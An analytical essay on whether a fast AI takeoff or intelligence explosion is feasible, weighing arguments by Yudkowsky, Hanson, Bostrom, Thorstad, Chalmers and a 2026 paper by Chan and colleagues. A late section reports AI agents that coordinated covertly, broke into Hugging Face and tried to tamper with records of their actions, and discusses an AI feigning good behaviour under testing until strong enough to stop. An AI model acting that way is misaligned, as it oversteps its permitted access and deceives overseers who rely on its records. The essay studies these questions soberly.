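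Deutsch doesn't predict when discoveries will happen. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he told Horgan that only the laws of physics can make it impossible to create knowledge, but that progress comes only through "piecemeal, tentative improvements". *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* adds that nothing guarantees success.

Yudkowsky makes the same distinction about making powerful AI safe. In *AGI Ruin* he stresses that he isn't calling anything impossible in principle. He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that really work, they could probably use it to build a safe system. He is pessimistic because they don't have that textbook. Someone who expects a fast takeoff should apply the same test to capability. A future textbook on AI design would make a takeoff easy, but in a real takeoff the AI would have to discover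 the ideas in it, and quickly.

### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain is a physical object, so human-level intelligence is physically possible. Because the brain is an actual case, it is much better evidence than the lack of a known prohibition. Anyone who argues that only living tissue can produce this intelligence would need to say what tissue does that no machine could copy.

The human brain is poor evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. People had watched birds fly for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, and Yudkowsky remarked that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know is that birds somehow do it. He also discussed a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated the brain's computing power and calculated that supercomputers would match it by about 2008. The supercomputers arrived on time, but human-level AI did not,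 because nobody knew what program to run on them.

A method that has already worked can also be impractical. Natural selection produced general intelligence once, so a big enough simulation of evolution should produce it again. Yudkowsky agreed that this would work eventually, but said it might take a computer the size of the Moon and a quintillion simulated planets.

None of this shows that anything can be smarter than a person. Yudkowsky's best argument that something can be is that people are roughly the least intelligent creatures that could have built computers. If some smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough to produce a technological civilisation, he wrote, "we would be having this conversation at that lower level of intelligence instead". It would be a strange coincidence if people were also close to the most intelligent creatures possible.

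He also listed physical reasons to expect room for improvement. Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. They give off about a million times the theoretical minimum of heat for each operation. He concluded that it should be physically possible to run a brain a million times faster without even shrinking or cooling it. At that speed a year of thought would take 32 seconds, and all the time since Socrates would fit into about 21 hours. (Yudkowsky told the Jane Street audience eight, which is too low.)

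*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* disputes the figure for heat and argues that brains are far closer to the physical limits than Yudkowsky thinks. This objection matters less than it seems to, because a faster brain could use more power. A brain uses about 20 watts, so even if it could not be made more efficient, running one a million times faster would take 20 megawatts, which is the power supply of a data centre. One commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* made a similar point, that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. The answer was that the first superintelligence would presumably be that big already, and that anyone who imagines larger ones should estimate how much computing power they need.

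That request was fair because a machine that needs its own power station is harder to copy than one that fits on a desk. But the two sides were arguing about the size and running costs of a finished machine, and neither figure shows how long it would take to design one.

### Chimpanzees and the cost of a better brain

Yudkowsky looked to human evolution for evidence about the search itself. Natural selection works slowly, by preserving small random changes that prove useful. Yudkowsky treated it as a roughly constant effort without any insight. If better brains got steadily harder to find this way, progress should have slowed as brains approached human intelligence.

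Yudkowsky concluded that the search for better brains had met no diminishing returns up to at least the human level, and that returns had probably increased. *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long to become *Homo sapiens* as *Homo habilis* had taken to become *Homo erectus*. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only about five million years ago, and human brains are now about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. People can build toys "a thousand times as neat", as he put it, but their brains did not need a thousand times as much tissue, a thousand times as many genes or, as far as he could tell, a thousand times as much selection pressure.

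He then contrasted the brains of human ancestors, which took about five million years to grow fivefold, with a successful AI, which might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He argued that if blind evolution gained so much from a modest increase in brain size, an AI at least as good as evolution at writing software to use the extra hardware should gain a great deal from an enormous increase.

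Yudkowsky warned that humans might have hardly more mental power than chimpanzees, with a few changes in organization that waste less of it. In that case, another sixfold increase in processing power might not produce superhuman intelligence. He also said that the sharp difference between the two species only "lightly" suggests a threshold in intelligence, and that it might not apply to AI at all.

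Hanson answered that the factor of four was "far from sufficient" to show that natural selection doesn't hit diminishing returns. He was right, because measuring returns requires comparing the gain in ability with the increase in brain size, and nobody has a scale for ability. Suppose that ability rises as brain size to the power k. Returns to size then diminish if k is below 1 and increase if it is above 1. The table shows what k would be, given a brain four times as large, under three guesses about how much more able humans are than chimpanzees.

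| Human ability compared with a chimpanzee's | k | Returns to brain size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.5 | diminishing |
| 4 times | 1 | constant |
| 100 times | 3.3 | increasing |

The skulls are the same size in every row. Yudkowsky relied on the last row, since humans have cities and laboratories and chimpanzees don't. But those are the achievements of a civilisation, and Hanson thought the key human advantage behind them was culture. Language let people pass on what they learned, so discoveries accumulated over thousands of generations. Culture of this kind has little effect until it can sustain itself, and then it has a large one. A small difference between the brains of two species could therefore lead to an enormous difference in what they achieve.

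Yudkowsky replied with the example of Kanzi, an ape who grew up among researchers and picked up an impressive amount of what they were trying to teach his mother. Kanzi had access to human culture and still didn't become a scientist. Hanson said that most animals, however clever, won't take orders, and that tame chimpanzees could do many jobs, even in a laboratory. Yudkowsky asked whether they could be innovators. He had the better of this exchange, because culture can't be the whole explanation if an ape surrounded by it doesn't learn to do research. But the example shows only that an ape's brain isn't good enough for science, not how much better a human brain is or how hard the next improvement would be to find.

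Jebari and Lundborg (2018) develop the point about culture in *The intelligence explosion revisited* by separating intelligence, the thinking power of one individual, from what they call techne, a more general ability to solve problems with the help of tools and technology. Human intelligence has changed little over history, while techne has grown enormously. They expect machines to overtake human techne slowly, partly for this reason and partly because techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does.

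In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding similarly treats human ingenuity as one part of a large system of tools that produces new tools. He argues elsewhere that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would be no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. People might then improve them more quickly, but many machines already reach 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so nobody can double their efficiency more than once or twice. This is a good objection to equating a smarter AI with a more powerful civilisation. It is a weaker objection to a takeoff in software, because software could get much better before physical infrastructure does.

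*My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* interprets the same brains differently. It argues that human brains probably differ from those of other primates mainly in scale, and that AI systems have likewise improved more through larger models and more data than through redesign. This partly supports Yudkowsky, since it means that a bigger brain of the same kind is better. But it also means that progress depends on chips and data, which an AI can't produce just by rewriting its own code.

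This evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because only a species that evolved far enough to do science can ask whether anything slowed its evolution. Even if nearly every lineage gets stuck, the species that asks will find no long stall in its own record. Chimpanzee brains are still a quarter of the size of ours after the same five million years of evolution.

Even if Yudkowsky was right that returns did not diminish, the only speed on record for this kind of improvement is one fourfold increase in about five million years. A designer would have to work 2.5 million times faster than evolution to make a comparable improvement in two years. An intelligent designer might manage that. Yudkowsky pointed out at Jane Street that people built factories in far less time than evolution took to produce ribosomes, the tiny structures that assemble proteins in cells. But better minds may be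 much harder to invent than factories.

### Correcting the flaws

Yudkowsky also argued from the visible flaws in human thinking, using the Wason selection task as his example in 2011. In a typical version, four cards show 4, 7, E and K, and each has a number on one side and a letter on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with an even number on one side has a vowel on the other. Most people correctly turn over the 4 but leave the K, although an even number on its back would break the rule. Yudkowsky found it remarkable that an organ with billions of neurons fails at this.

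He had said in 2008 that correcting such flaws would be enough to take an AI past the human level, and Hanson had replied with his remark about the overweight car bumper.

Yudkowsky's claim is stronger than the bumper comparison suggests, provided that someone has already built a human-level AI whose parts its developers can inspect and change. Improving one part of that AI would be much easier than inventing it, just as fitting a lighter bumper is much easier than inventing the car. An AI with human abilities that never got tired and made no mistakes on the Wason task would be somewhat better than any human, so it is reasonable to believe that human level is not a natural stopping place.

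But the list of known flaws is finite. Even if Yudkowsky's guess of a thousandfold speedup was right, developers could make that gain only once, and it would speed up only the thinking. If half of a research project is spent waiting for experiments, thinking a thousand times faster makes the whole project about twice as fast. A fast takeoff would need a long series of further improvements after the obvious ones, and an AI would have to find them without known flaws to guide it.

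Some of the flaws may be sensible trade-offs. Hanson argued in 2011 that any mind has to give up some reliability to save time and energy, and that it isn't clear people suffer much from their biases in the choices they usually face. A brain that checked every inference might pass the Wason task but think too slowly to cross a road safely. Hanson accepted that cheaper computing would let a machine check more, but he didn't count that as a new insight into how to design minds.

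Hanson also compared minds to cities. New York has obvious flaws, such as badly placed roads and subway lines, but he predicted that few people would move to a better-planned city in the desert, because New York's value lies in the millions of people doing particular things there. He thought that a mind, too, is good mostly because of the many things it knows. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a definite function and a few major parts. If he is right, a handful of insights might transform an AI, whereas on Hanson's view improvement means collecting a vast amount of detail, which takes longer. Listing the flaws in human reasoning doesn't help to decide between these views, because cars and cities both have plenty of flaws.

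### A level and a rate

By late 2026, AI systems that people had already built were a better existence proof than the brain for some kinds of thinking. For example, OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 Pro solved problem 1196 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another.

Jared Lichtman, who had proved another of Erdős's conjectures about primitive sets in his doctorate, said the solution was from "The Book". That was Erdős's name for an imaginary volume containing the most elegant proof of every theorem.

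An achievement like this proves that the system's level of ability was feasible, as well as physically possible, because a real company reached it with the chips, money and staff it had. The result also makes it very hard to argue that AI could never improve itself because it could never have an original idea that good researchers had missed. Anyone who relied on that argument should now give a higher probability to a fast takeoff being feasible.

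An AI's solution to a hard problem doesn't show how fast AI can improve itself. Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt, discusses both the hardest problems that AI can solve and whether there is convincing evidence that AI is speeding up mathematical research. An answer to the first question doesn't settle the second, and neither settles how fast AI can improve itself. Let A(t) be an AI system's ability at time t, and let L be the ability needed to solve some problem. If the system solves the problem at time t, then A(t) is at least L, but this doesn't determine the rate of improvement, dA/dt. That rate also includes gains from human researchers and extra chips, and only the part that comes from the AI's own research counts as self-improvement.

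An AI can solve many problems quickly without improving itself. A company could finish a model in June, never change it again, and set it to work on a hundred famous open problems. By December the model might have solved the thirty within its ability, and it would then solve no more. This would be easy to mistake for an intelligence explosion, even though the rate of self-improvement was zero.

Results from successive models would be more informative, because they would show how quickly ability was rising. Researchers would still have to work out how much of the rise came from AI. They would also need evidence from AI research itself, because mathematics is an unusually favourable case. A computer can check a finished proof without any experiment, while testing a new idea for training an AI usually requires training one.

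## Did later arguments close the gap?

After the 2008 debate, writers on both sides became clearer about what a fast takeoff would require, but they found it much harder to show that those requirements would be met.

### Absent defeaters

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, concluded that there will be AI far beyond human level "before too long, absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war, a ban on the research or a general loss of interest in it could each do that. Chalmers deliberately kept the definition narrow, because if a defeater were anything that prevents a takeoff, his conclusion would be true almost by definition.

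Chalmers's qualification about defeaters limits his claim to what people and machines would be able to do, rather than what we should expect them to do. Someone who is sure that governments will ban the research can therefore still agree with him. Running out of good ideas for improving AI would not count as a defeater, however, because the capacity would then not exist. Chalmers still had to show that it does, and for that he relied on the premise that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The qualification doesn't support that premise.

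Chalmers's treatment of resources also leaves a gap. He lists resource limitations among the defeaters, but says in a note that some of them might instead show that the capacity was never there, and that the choice hardly matters for his purposes. The choice matters a great deal for feasibility, because if a shortage of chips is a defeater, his conclusion is about developers who have all the chips they need, and it could be true even if no real developer ever gets that many. He also allows decades for the step from slightly superhuman to far superhuman AI, though he thinks "within years" would be reasonable, so his conclusion could come true without a fast takeoff.

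### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, put the question in a form that evidence could answer. He left it to other writers to reply to people who think an intelligence explosion is impossible in principle, and he set aside whether governments might prevent one. He wanted to avoid circular arguments in which someone dismisses an explosion because monitors would stop it, then dismisses the failure of the monitors because an explosion is impossible. That left a question about feasibility from a stated starting point. He asked how large the returns are when an AI uses its improvements in thinking to improve its thinking further, assuming that it is trying to improve as fast as it can and faces only the obstacles that already exist.

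Yudkowsky returned to his comparison with a nuclear pile. In the pile that Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 more, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a takeoff likewise depends on the generation time as well as the returns. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory is like a pile that depends on its late neutrons, while one that can rewrite its own software might not have to wait.

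He described three ways the returns might turn out:

- In a "fizzle", returns grow only as the logarithm of the effort. Using logarithms to base 10, an AI that puts in a million units of work gains 6 units of ability. If it adds those 6 units to its effort, the next result is about 6.000003, so the loop has practically stopped.
- In a "combustion", AI gradually joins the world economy and growth stays roughly exponential, at a faster rate. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson.
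- In an "explosion", an AI invests its gains in things people have never been able to change about themselves, such as the size and speed of their brains, and its growth soon leaves human growth far behind.

The evidence he discussed is mixed. Giving a chess program exponentially more computing power raises its rating only linearly, which suggests that self-improvement would fizzle out. But chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than the hardware. He proposed that each side write down its curve for the returns and say which historical observations would refute it. He admitted that nobody understood well how hard it is to improve a general AI.

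This was an advance on asking what is prohibited, but Yudkowsky was less careful when he summarised his thesis. He wrote that an AI "can potentially grow in capability on a timescale that seems fast", and that this implies that plans which rely on people reacting in time are unlikely to work in the long run. This moves from what an AI can potentially do to what is likely. The words "in the long run" partly justify this step, because if a fast rise is feasible and people keep building AIs, one of them will probably rise fast eventually. But that only works if "can potentially" means "feasible", and the rest of the paper treats feasibility as an open problem.

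### Bostrom's fraction

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of a takeoff with a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. The equation is therefore true by definition and would hold even if self-improvement stalled. Any evidence for a fast takeoff has to come from what Bostrom says about the two quantities.

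Suppose the AI does all the design work, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, dI/dt is proportional to I and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, dI/dt is proportional to I² and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time, which is 18 months in one of Bostrom's examples. All three cases in the table start at the same speed, which makes the first reach infinity at 18 months.

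| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Time for intelligence to double | Time for it to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| halves | 9 months | 18 months |
| stays the same | 12 months | 10 years |
| doubles | 18 months | 1,500 years |

These takeoffs look fairly similar early on, so someone who saw only the first doubling could have trouble telling which one was under way.

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) examines several reasons Bostrom gave for expecting low recalcitrance. Bostrom argued that if the first human-level AI is a computer copy of a human brain, engineers could quickly simplify it or copy other brains. He also argued that an AI could absorb the whole Library of Congress or run on more and faster hardware. Thorstad finds all this plausible but sees no reason to think it would lead to superintelligence. Bostrom also suggested that a single clever software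 insight might be the only thing missing, or that an AI might reach a point where it could use its general reasoning to improve itself. Thorstad replies that these suggestions only restate the hope of an intelligence explosion, and that it would take evidence to move them from "bare possibility to scientific plausibility". He is right that "might" doesn't support a forecast, and by his account Bostrom was making one, since he thought a takeoff within minutes to years highly likely.

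Bostrom also argued from history. He asked readers to suppose that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant design effort, which he thought roughly matched Moore's Law plus progress in software. Recalcitrance would then have been falling in inverse proportion to the systems' capacity. Thorstad objects that the effort wasn't constant, because the research needed to double chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

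This correction makes surprisingly little difference if recalcitrance is, as Bostrom defines it, the effort needed to add one more unit. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the last. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years. A doubling at the end took 18 times as much effort as one at the start but added about three million times as many transistors. The effort per added transistor therefore fell more than 150,000-fold, nearly as steeply as Bostrom assumed.

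Thorstad's better objection is that intelligence does not grow in proportion to the number of transistors. Chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If each doubling of hardware adds the same amount of intelligence, then the eighteenfold rise in effort per doubling is an eighteenfold rise in recalcitrance.

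So recalcitrance fell enormously or rose eighteenfold over the same history, depending on how we convert transistors into intelligence. The relevant measure for a takeoff is how much AI research a system can do, and we can't get that from transistor counts or chess ratings.

### Gradual or sudden

In late 2021 Yudkowsky debated takeoff speeds with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected a gradual takeoff. Christiano called a takeoff gradual if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at research, many companies will have built AIs that are fairly good at it. Those companies will use their AIs because so much money is at stake, so growth should pick up well before the most dramatic stage.

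Yudkowsky expected AI to have little effect on the economy until near the end, partly because regulation and slow institutions would keep it out of many industries. He thought AI could then cross a threshold and change everything quickly, as human intelligence had. Christiano replied that chimpanzees had not been selected for their ability to develop technology. He argued that AI developers want useful abilities at every stage, so they are less likely to miss a large gain until late in the process.

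Christiano's argument is a good reason to doubt that a sudden jump would come without an earlier speedup in economic growth. But it doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because the slower doubling of the economy could come first and AI could still go from human level to far superhuman within two years. Both men expected AI to make the economy grow many times faster than it ever had. They were arguing about how such growth would begin, so their exchange could not show that such growth was feasible.

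Christiano and Yudkowsky did find something to bet on, namely whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this about an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard. Someone evenly split between the two men's views of AI progress should then have moved to about two to one in favour of Yudkowsky's. However, like the Erdős result, the medals did not show whether self-improvement speeds up.

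### When "if" becomes "when"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann had described a more general version of the problem in 2007, in a critique of the ethics of nanotechnology. He noticed that many arguments begin with an "if" about a technology that might one day exist and then move to a consequence that supposedly demands attention now. By the second half of the sentence, readers have started to treat the technology as if it were on its way. For example, someone might write that if AI can redesign itself within days, governments will have no time to respond, and then discuss at length what governments must do about it. Each step in that discussion may be sound, but none of them makes it more likely that AI will be able to redesign itself that quickly.

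Conditionals are often useful, for example in planning a fire drill. Nordmann's criticism applies to how people use them, and the mistake is to treat a detailed account of a technology's consequences as evidence about the technology itself. Nordmann also argued that ethical attention is scarce and shouldn't go to futures that aren't credible, but whether a future is credible depends on evidence, which his point about grammar can't provide.

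In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher complained of an "absurdly low modal standard" in debates about AI risk, though he was writing about deception rather than the speed of a takeoff. Critics of Bostrom had suggested testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaved well. Bostrom answered that an unfriendly AI might behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Danaher compared this answer to sceptical theists' claim that apparently pointless suffering is no evidence against God, because for all we know God has reasons we can't understand. In both cases, someone appeals to a mind far greater than ours to argue that we can't infer how things are from how they look.

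Danaher pointed out that if good behaviour never counts as evidence, then IBM's Watson, a computer that had won a television quiz show, might already be a superintelligence biding its time. He thought this could show either that Bostrom's reasoning was absurd or that people should be far more worried than Bostrom was, since we have little idea what a superintelligence could do. He did not choose between them, and asked participants in the debate to decide what their standard should be.

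People can make the same move in arguments about takeoff. If someone says that AI has improved gradually so far, someone else can answer that for all we know the threshold is just ahead. That is a fair reply to anyone who claims to be certain that progress will stay gradual. But if we accept it as a reason to dismiss every observation of gradual progress, then no observation could count against a sudden takeoff, and the past fifteen years would have taught us nothing about how likely one is.

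Under a better standard, evidence would make a possibility more or less credible, as has already happened with AI deception. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe an incident in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on separate cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into the company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident shows that AI systems can try to hide their conduct, which was previously only something that people couldn't rule out. It doesn't show that an AI could keep up a deception for years, as Bostrom imagined.

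### Who owes the evidence?

Thorstad distinguishes possibility from support more plainly than almost anyone else in this debate. He writes that it is not enough for very fast growth to be "physically possible, fail to be ruled out by our evidence", or have a few suggestive considerations in its favour. He puts the burden of proof on people who expect an intelligence explosion because he considers it an extraordinary claim, by which he means one with a low probability before anyone looks at the specific evidence. Until they provide excellent reasons, he says, everyone else should give it a low probability. Chalmers had divided the burden, asking opponents to say which obstacle would stop an explosion and proponents to show that no obstacle would.

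As in 2008, neither side can win by default, so Thorstad's low probability needs support too. Part of that support comes from past cases in which rapid growth levelled off. In 1960, a well-known model predicted that the human population would become infinite by 2026, but in 2026 it was a little over eight billion. Extrapolating explosive growth is clearly risky. The case is good evidence that such growth ends, but weaker evidence about how far it can go first, since the population still more than doubled after 1960.

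Thorstad's other reasons have the same limitation. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, as in drug research, where a billion dollars bought more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He also argues that growth "eventually" runs into physical limits. But an AI could become far superhuman before either slowed it down much, and Thorstad doesn't show how far above human level the slowdown would begin. Finally, he points out that if a tenth of a process can't be made faster, the whole process can speed up at most tenfold. That would still fit three years of progress into less than four months, so a bottleneck can limit an intelligence explosion without preventing one.

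Thorstad says that his reasons don't make the hypothesis physically impossible, but elsewhere he goes further and says that its falsity "should be uncontroversial". His arguments show that the case for a very large and sustained explosion was weak, and they give some reasons to doubt that one would happen, but they don't establish that stronger claim.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* responds to this kind of criticism by conceding that the most extreme takeoff scenarios are highly improbable. It defends as credible the weaker idea that recursive self-improvement may quickly change the capabilities of AI models enough to matter for safety. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, likewise separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying and has much better arguments behind it.

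This is a sensible reply to Thorstad, who criticizes arguments for growth that continues until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. An AI doesn't need to be a thousand times as intelligent as a person to be dangerous. But the reply narrows the gap partly because it makes a weaker claim. "May" and "credible" mean that this claim is probable enough, given the evidence, to worry about. Someone could accept that and still doubt that a fast takeoff is feasible.

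The paper by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson depends heavily on the assumption that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the research effort. In an online discussion of the paper, one of them defended this assumption by imagining a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. Copies of Ava might be better than new employees, because a company that keeps hiring has to settle for less talented people. A critic agreed that a few copies would help, but said that a company of only Avas would share all her blind spots and become a "groupthink factory". Neither of them had measured what happens to research when most of the researchers are copies.

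### The September 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues make the most careful recent case for taking an intelligence explosion seriously. Chan's coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and people who work at OpenAI and Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, and they focus on one driven by better software alone. They write that preliminary evidence suggests such an explosion "is possible".

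If "possible" meant only that nobody can rule out a software-driven explosion, the paper wouldn't need any evidence for its claim, because ignorance would be enough. The paper also uses the word in a stronger sense when it discusses experiments. It says the limited data suggest that such an explosion is *not* possible if experiments need computing power to grow in step with the largest training runs. "Not possible" must mean "not feasible" here, because the claim is about what would stop an explosion from happening. Readers will therefore naturally take the paper's headline claim to mean that an explosion is feasible.

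Their evidence is strongest on diminishing returns. Estimates from past AI research suggest that a fully automated research workforce could grow fast enough to outrun them, although the uncertainty is large. This is more than a failure to find an obstacle, because someone measured a quantity that could have come out too low. On the other obstacles they have much less to offer, and they say so:

- They call the evidence on computing power mixed, since nobody knows whether small experiments can keep predicting what will work in very large models.
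- Training data could be a bottleneck in fields such as biology, where a model has to wait for slow or expensive results from the real world.
- For tasks that are hard to automate, they rely on a theoretical model in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the problem. They have no data on which tasks will stay hard.
- They have no direct evidence on whether slow processes would hold up progress. A training run can take three months or more.

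They conclude that there is "a coherent pathway" to an explosion that is consistent with the existing evidence, but they say a fizzle is consistent with that evidence too. Any one of these obstacles might stop an explosion, so evidence that one can be overcome is not enough. If someone gives a 70% chance to overcoming each of four obstacles, and the four are independent, the chance of overcoming all of them is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If overcoming one makes overcoming the others more likely, perhaps because a clever enough AI would find a way around all of them, the chance could be as high as 70%.

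The evidence therefore supports an epistemic possibility. It also gives some support to feasibility but does not establish it. "Preliminary evidence suggests that an explosion may be feasible" would be a fair summary, and it is probably what Chan and colleagues meant, since the paper is full of hedges. They also mostly avoid the slide that Nordmann described by keeping to "would" and "if", although their last sentence begins "Once an intelligence explosion begins".

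They recommend that policymakers urgently get a clearer view of how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and prepare society to adapt to one. Because so much is at stake, a high enough probability of an explosion can justify these measures without proof that one is feasible. The urgency also requires a reason to think that an explosion could come soon, because a danger that is a century away would leave time to wait for better evidence. To argue that it could come soon, they rely partly on a trend in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. If this trend continues, by the middle of 2028 AI will be able to do research projects that take people several months. This forecast covers only the automation of research, and an explosion would also require the automated research to speed itself up.

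How much more evidence each of their recommendations needs depends on the burden or harm it would cause. Requiring companies to report how they divide their computing power between experiments and AI researchers would be a fairly small burden, and would help settle whether an explosion is feasible. Limiting how far AI capabilities may rise within a given period could delay medical cures and other benefits, so it needs stronger evidence. Chan and colleagues tell governments to consider such limits, and to weigh the harm from delay and the risk that officials would abuse the power by slowing some companies while sparing a favourite.

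## Should an unproven possibility be dismissed or acted on?

People who reject the step from "not ruled out" to "achievable" sometimes make the opposite mistake.

> Nobody has shown that rapid self-improvement is achievable.
>
> So rapid self-improvement is not achievable.

IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* lists a crude inductive argument among those AI researchers have given: machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will. That premise could be true whether or not a path to rapid self-improvement exists. The same reasoning would also imply that everyone now alive is immortal, because none of them has died yet.

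### Häggström's two hypotheses

In 2017 the mathematician Olle Häggström coined the word "vulgopopperian" for people who make this mistake by appealing to the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper had stressed an asymmetry between claims such as "all swans are white" and "at least one swan is not white". One black swan refutes the first claim, but no number of white swans can prove it. A vulgopopperian sees an asymmetry like this in every dispute, so he always requires his opponents to prove their hypothesis and takes his own for granted until they do.

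Häggström had in mind two colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, who had criticised his worries about superintelligence at a seminar. All three agreed that physics allows minds far more intelligent than ours. They disagreed about whether people could build one, which Häggström expressed as two hypotheses:

- **H1:** Superintelligence is hard. Human technology can't attain it by 2100, except perhaps by extreme luck.
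- **H2:** Superintelligence is relatively easy. Human technology can attain it by 2100 if progress continues unhampered.

According to Häggström, Lappin and Dubhashi treated a superintelligent AI like a black swan. In their view, building one would refute H1, but H1 stood until someone did. One argument for H2 was that engineers might scan a human brain and copy its structure onto faster hardware. Lappin and Dubhashi mentioned a possible complication and dismissed the whole proposal as a "mere logical possibility".

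Häggström then imagined a vulgopopperian who dislikes H1. This person argues that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be an obstacle, such as a theorem showing that finding a superintelligent design requires trying an astronomical number of bad ones, and that we should accept H2 until someone produces the obstacle. (Yudkowsky came close to this argument in 2008, when he asked Hanson for an argument that returns diminish.) Häggström thought both positions equally arbitrary.

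He was right, but his argument doesn't make the two hypotheses equally probable. Lappin and Dubhashi had some evidence for H1. They had written that the recent advances were in narrow tasks, mostly ones with plenty of labelled data, and that progress came in irregular spurts. Those were reasons to lower the probability of H2 at the time, even without a rule about which hypothesis to accept by default.

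Building a superintelligence would prove H2, but failing to build one before 2100 wouldn't prove H1. This swan asymmetry doesn't make either hypothesis more likely. It does make waiting for proof a bad policy, because people would have proof of H2 only once the machine they wanted to prepare for already existed.

### Uncertain, therefore safe

The blogger Scott Alexander describes a related mistake in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, which is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is too uncertain to predict. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Hardly anyone would be reassured by not knowing what to expect from it.

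Alexander looks for a better argument behind the fallacy and doesn't find one. One candidate is that there have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture began and none wiped out humanity. He answers that a human-like species has produced a more intelligent successor about a dozen times, and the successor wiped out its predecessor every time. The first record suggests a risk near 0% and the second a risk near 100%, so we need an argument for using one rather than the other.

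It would be a mistake to list a hundred possible outcomes and give disaster a 1% chance because it is one of them. Anyone could lower that estimate by adding harmless scenarios, such as a visit from friendly aliens. Yudkowsky's antiprediction has the same fault, because its answer depends on the choice of scale.

Others treat an unproven possibility as if it had no chance of being true. Alexander recalls doctors who found no studies of whether the new coronavirus could spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it could, although they also had no evidence that it couldn't.

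Alexander was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, whose *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) recommends "radical agnosticism" about where AI will lead and says that all the possible futures are distant, so the danger from AI shouldn't impress anyone very much. Alexander's charge fits that passage but not the whole essay, because Cowen supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it. Cowen also argues that the stable decades most Americans have lived through are ending anyway, so turning down AI would not preserve them. Alexander doesn't answer this argument, which compares the available options and doesn't depend on AI being harmless.

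Alexander also proposes a rule that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "are bloxors greeblic?", should give it a probability of 50%. The rule fails for takeoff, as it did for the digit of pi, because there are more than two possible outcomes. Everyone also knows more about AI than about bloxors, and Alexander doesn't apply the rule to AI. He gives a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and says that any number other than 50% needs a specific argument to support it.

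### When a missing observation counts

People who expect a takeoff often answer that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* (Brewer, 2024) credits the saying to Dugald Bell, a Victorian geologist who didn't follow it himself. Some of Bell's contemporaries believed that the sea had once risen high over the land. Bell objected in 1897 that such a sea would have left traces in innumerable places, and that hardly any had turned up. Their absence was therefore strong evidence against such a sea.

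The coelacanth is a contrasting case. This fish disappears from the fossil record in the age of the dinosaurs, and scientists thought it was extinct until someone caught a live one near South Africa in 1938. Fossils form so rarely that a gap in the record is weak evidence of extinction. As Yudkowsky explains in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, a missing observation is stronger evidence against a hypothesis when the hypothesis made the observation more likely.

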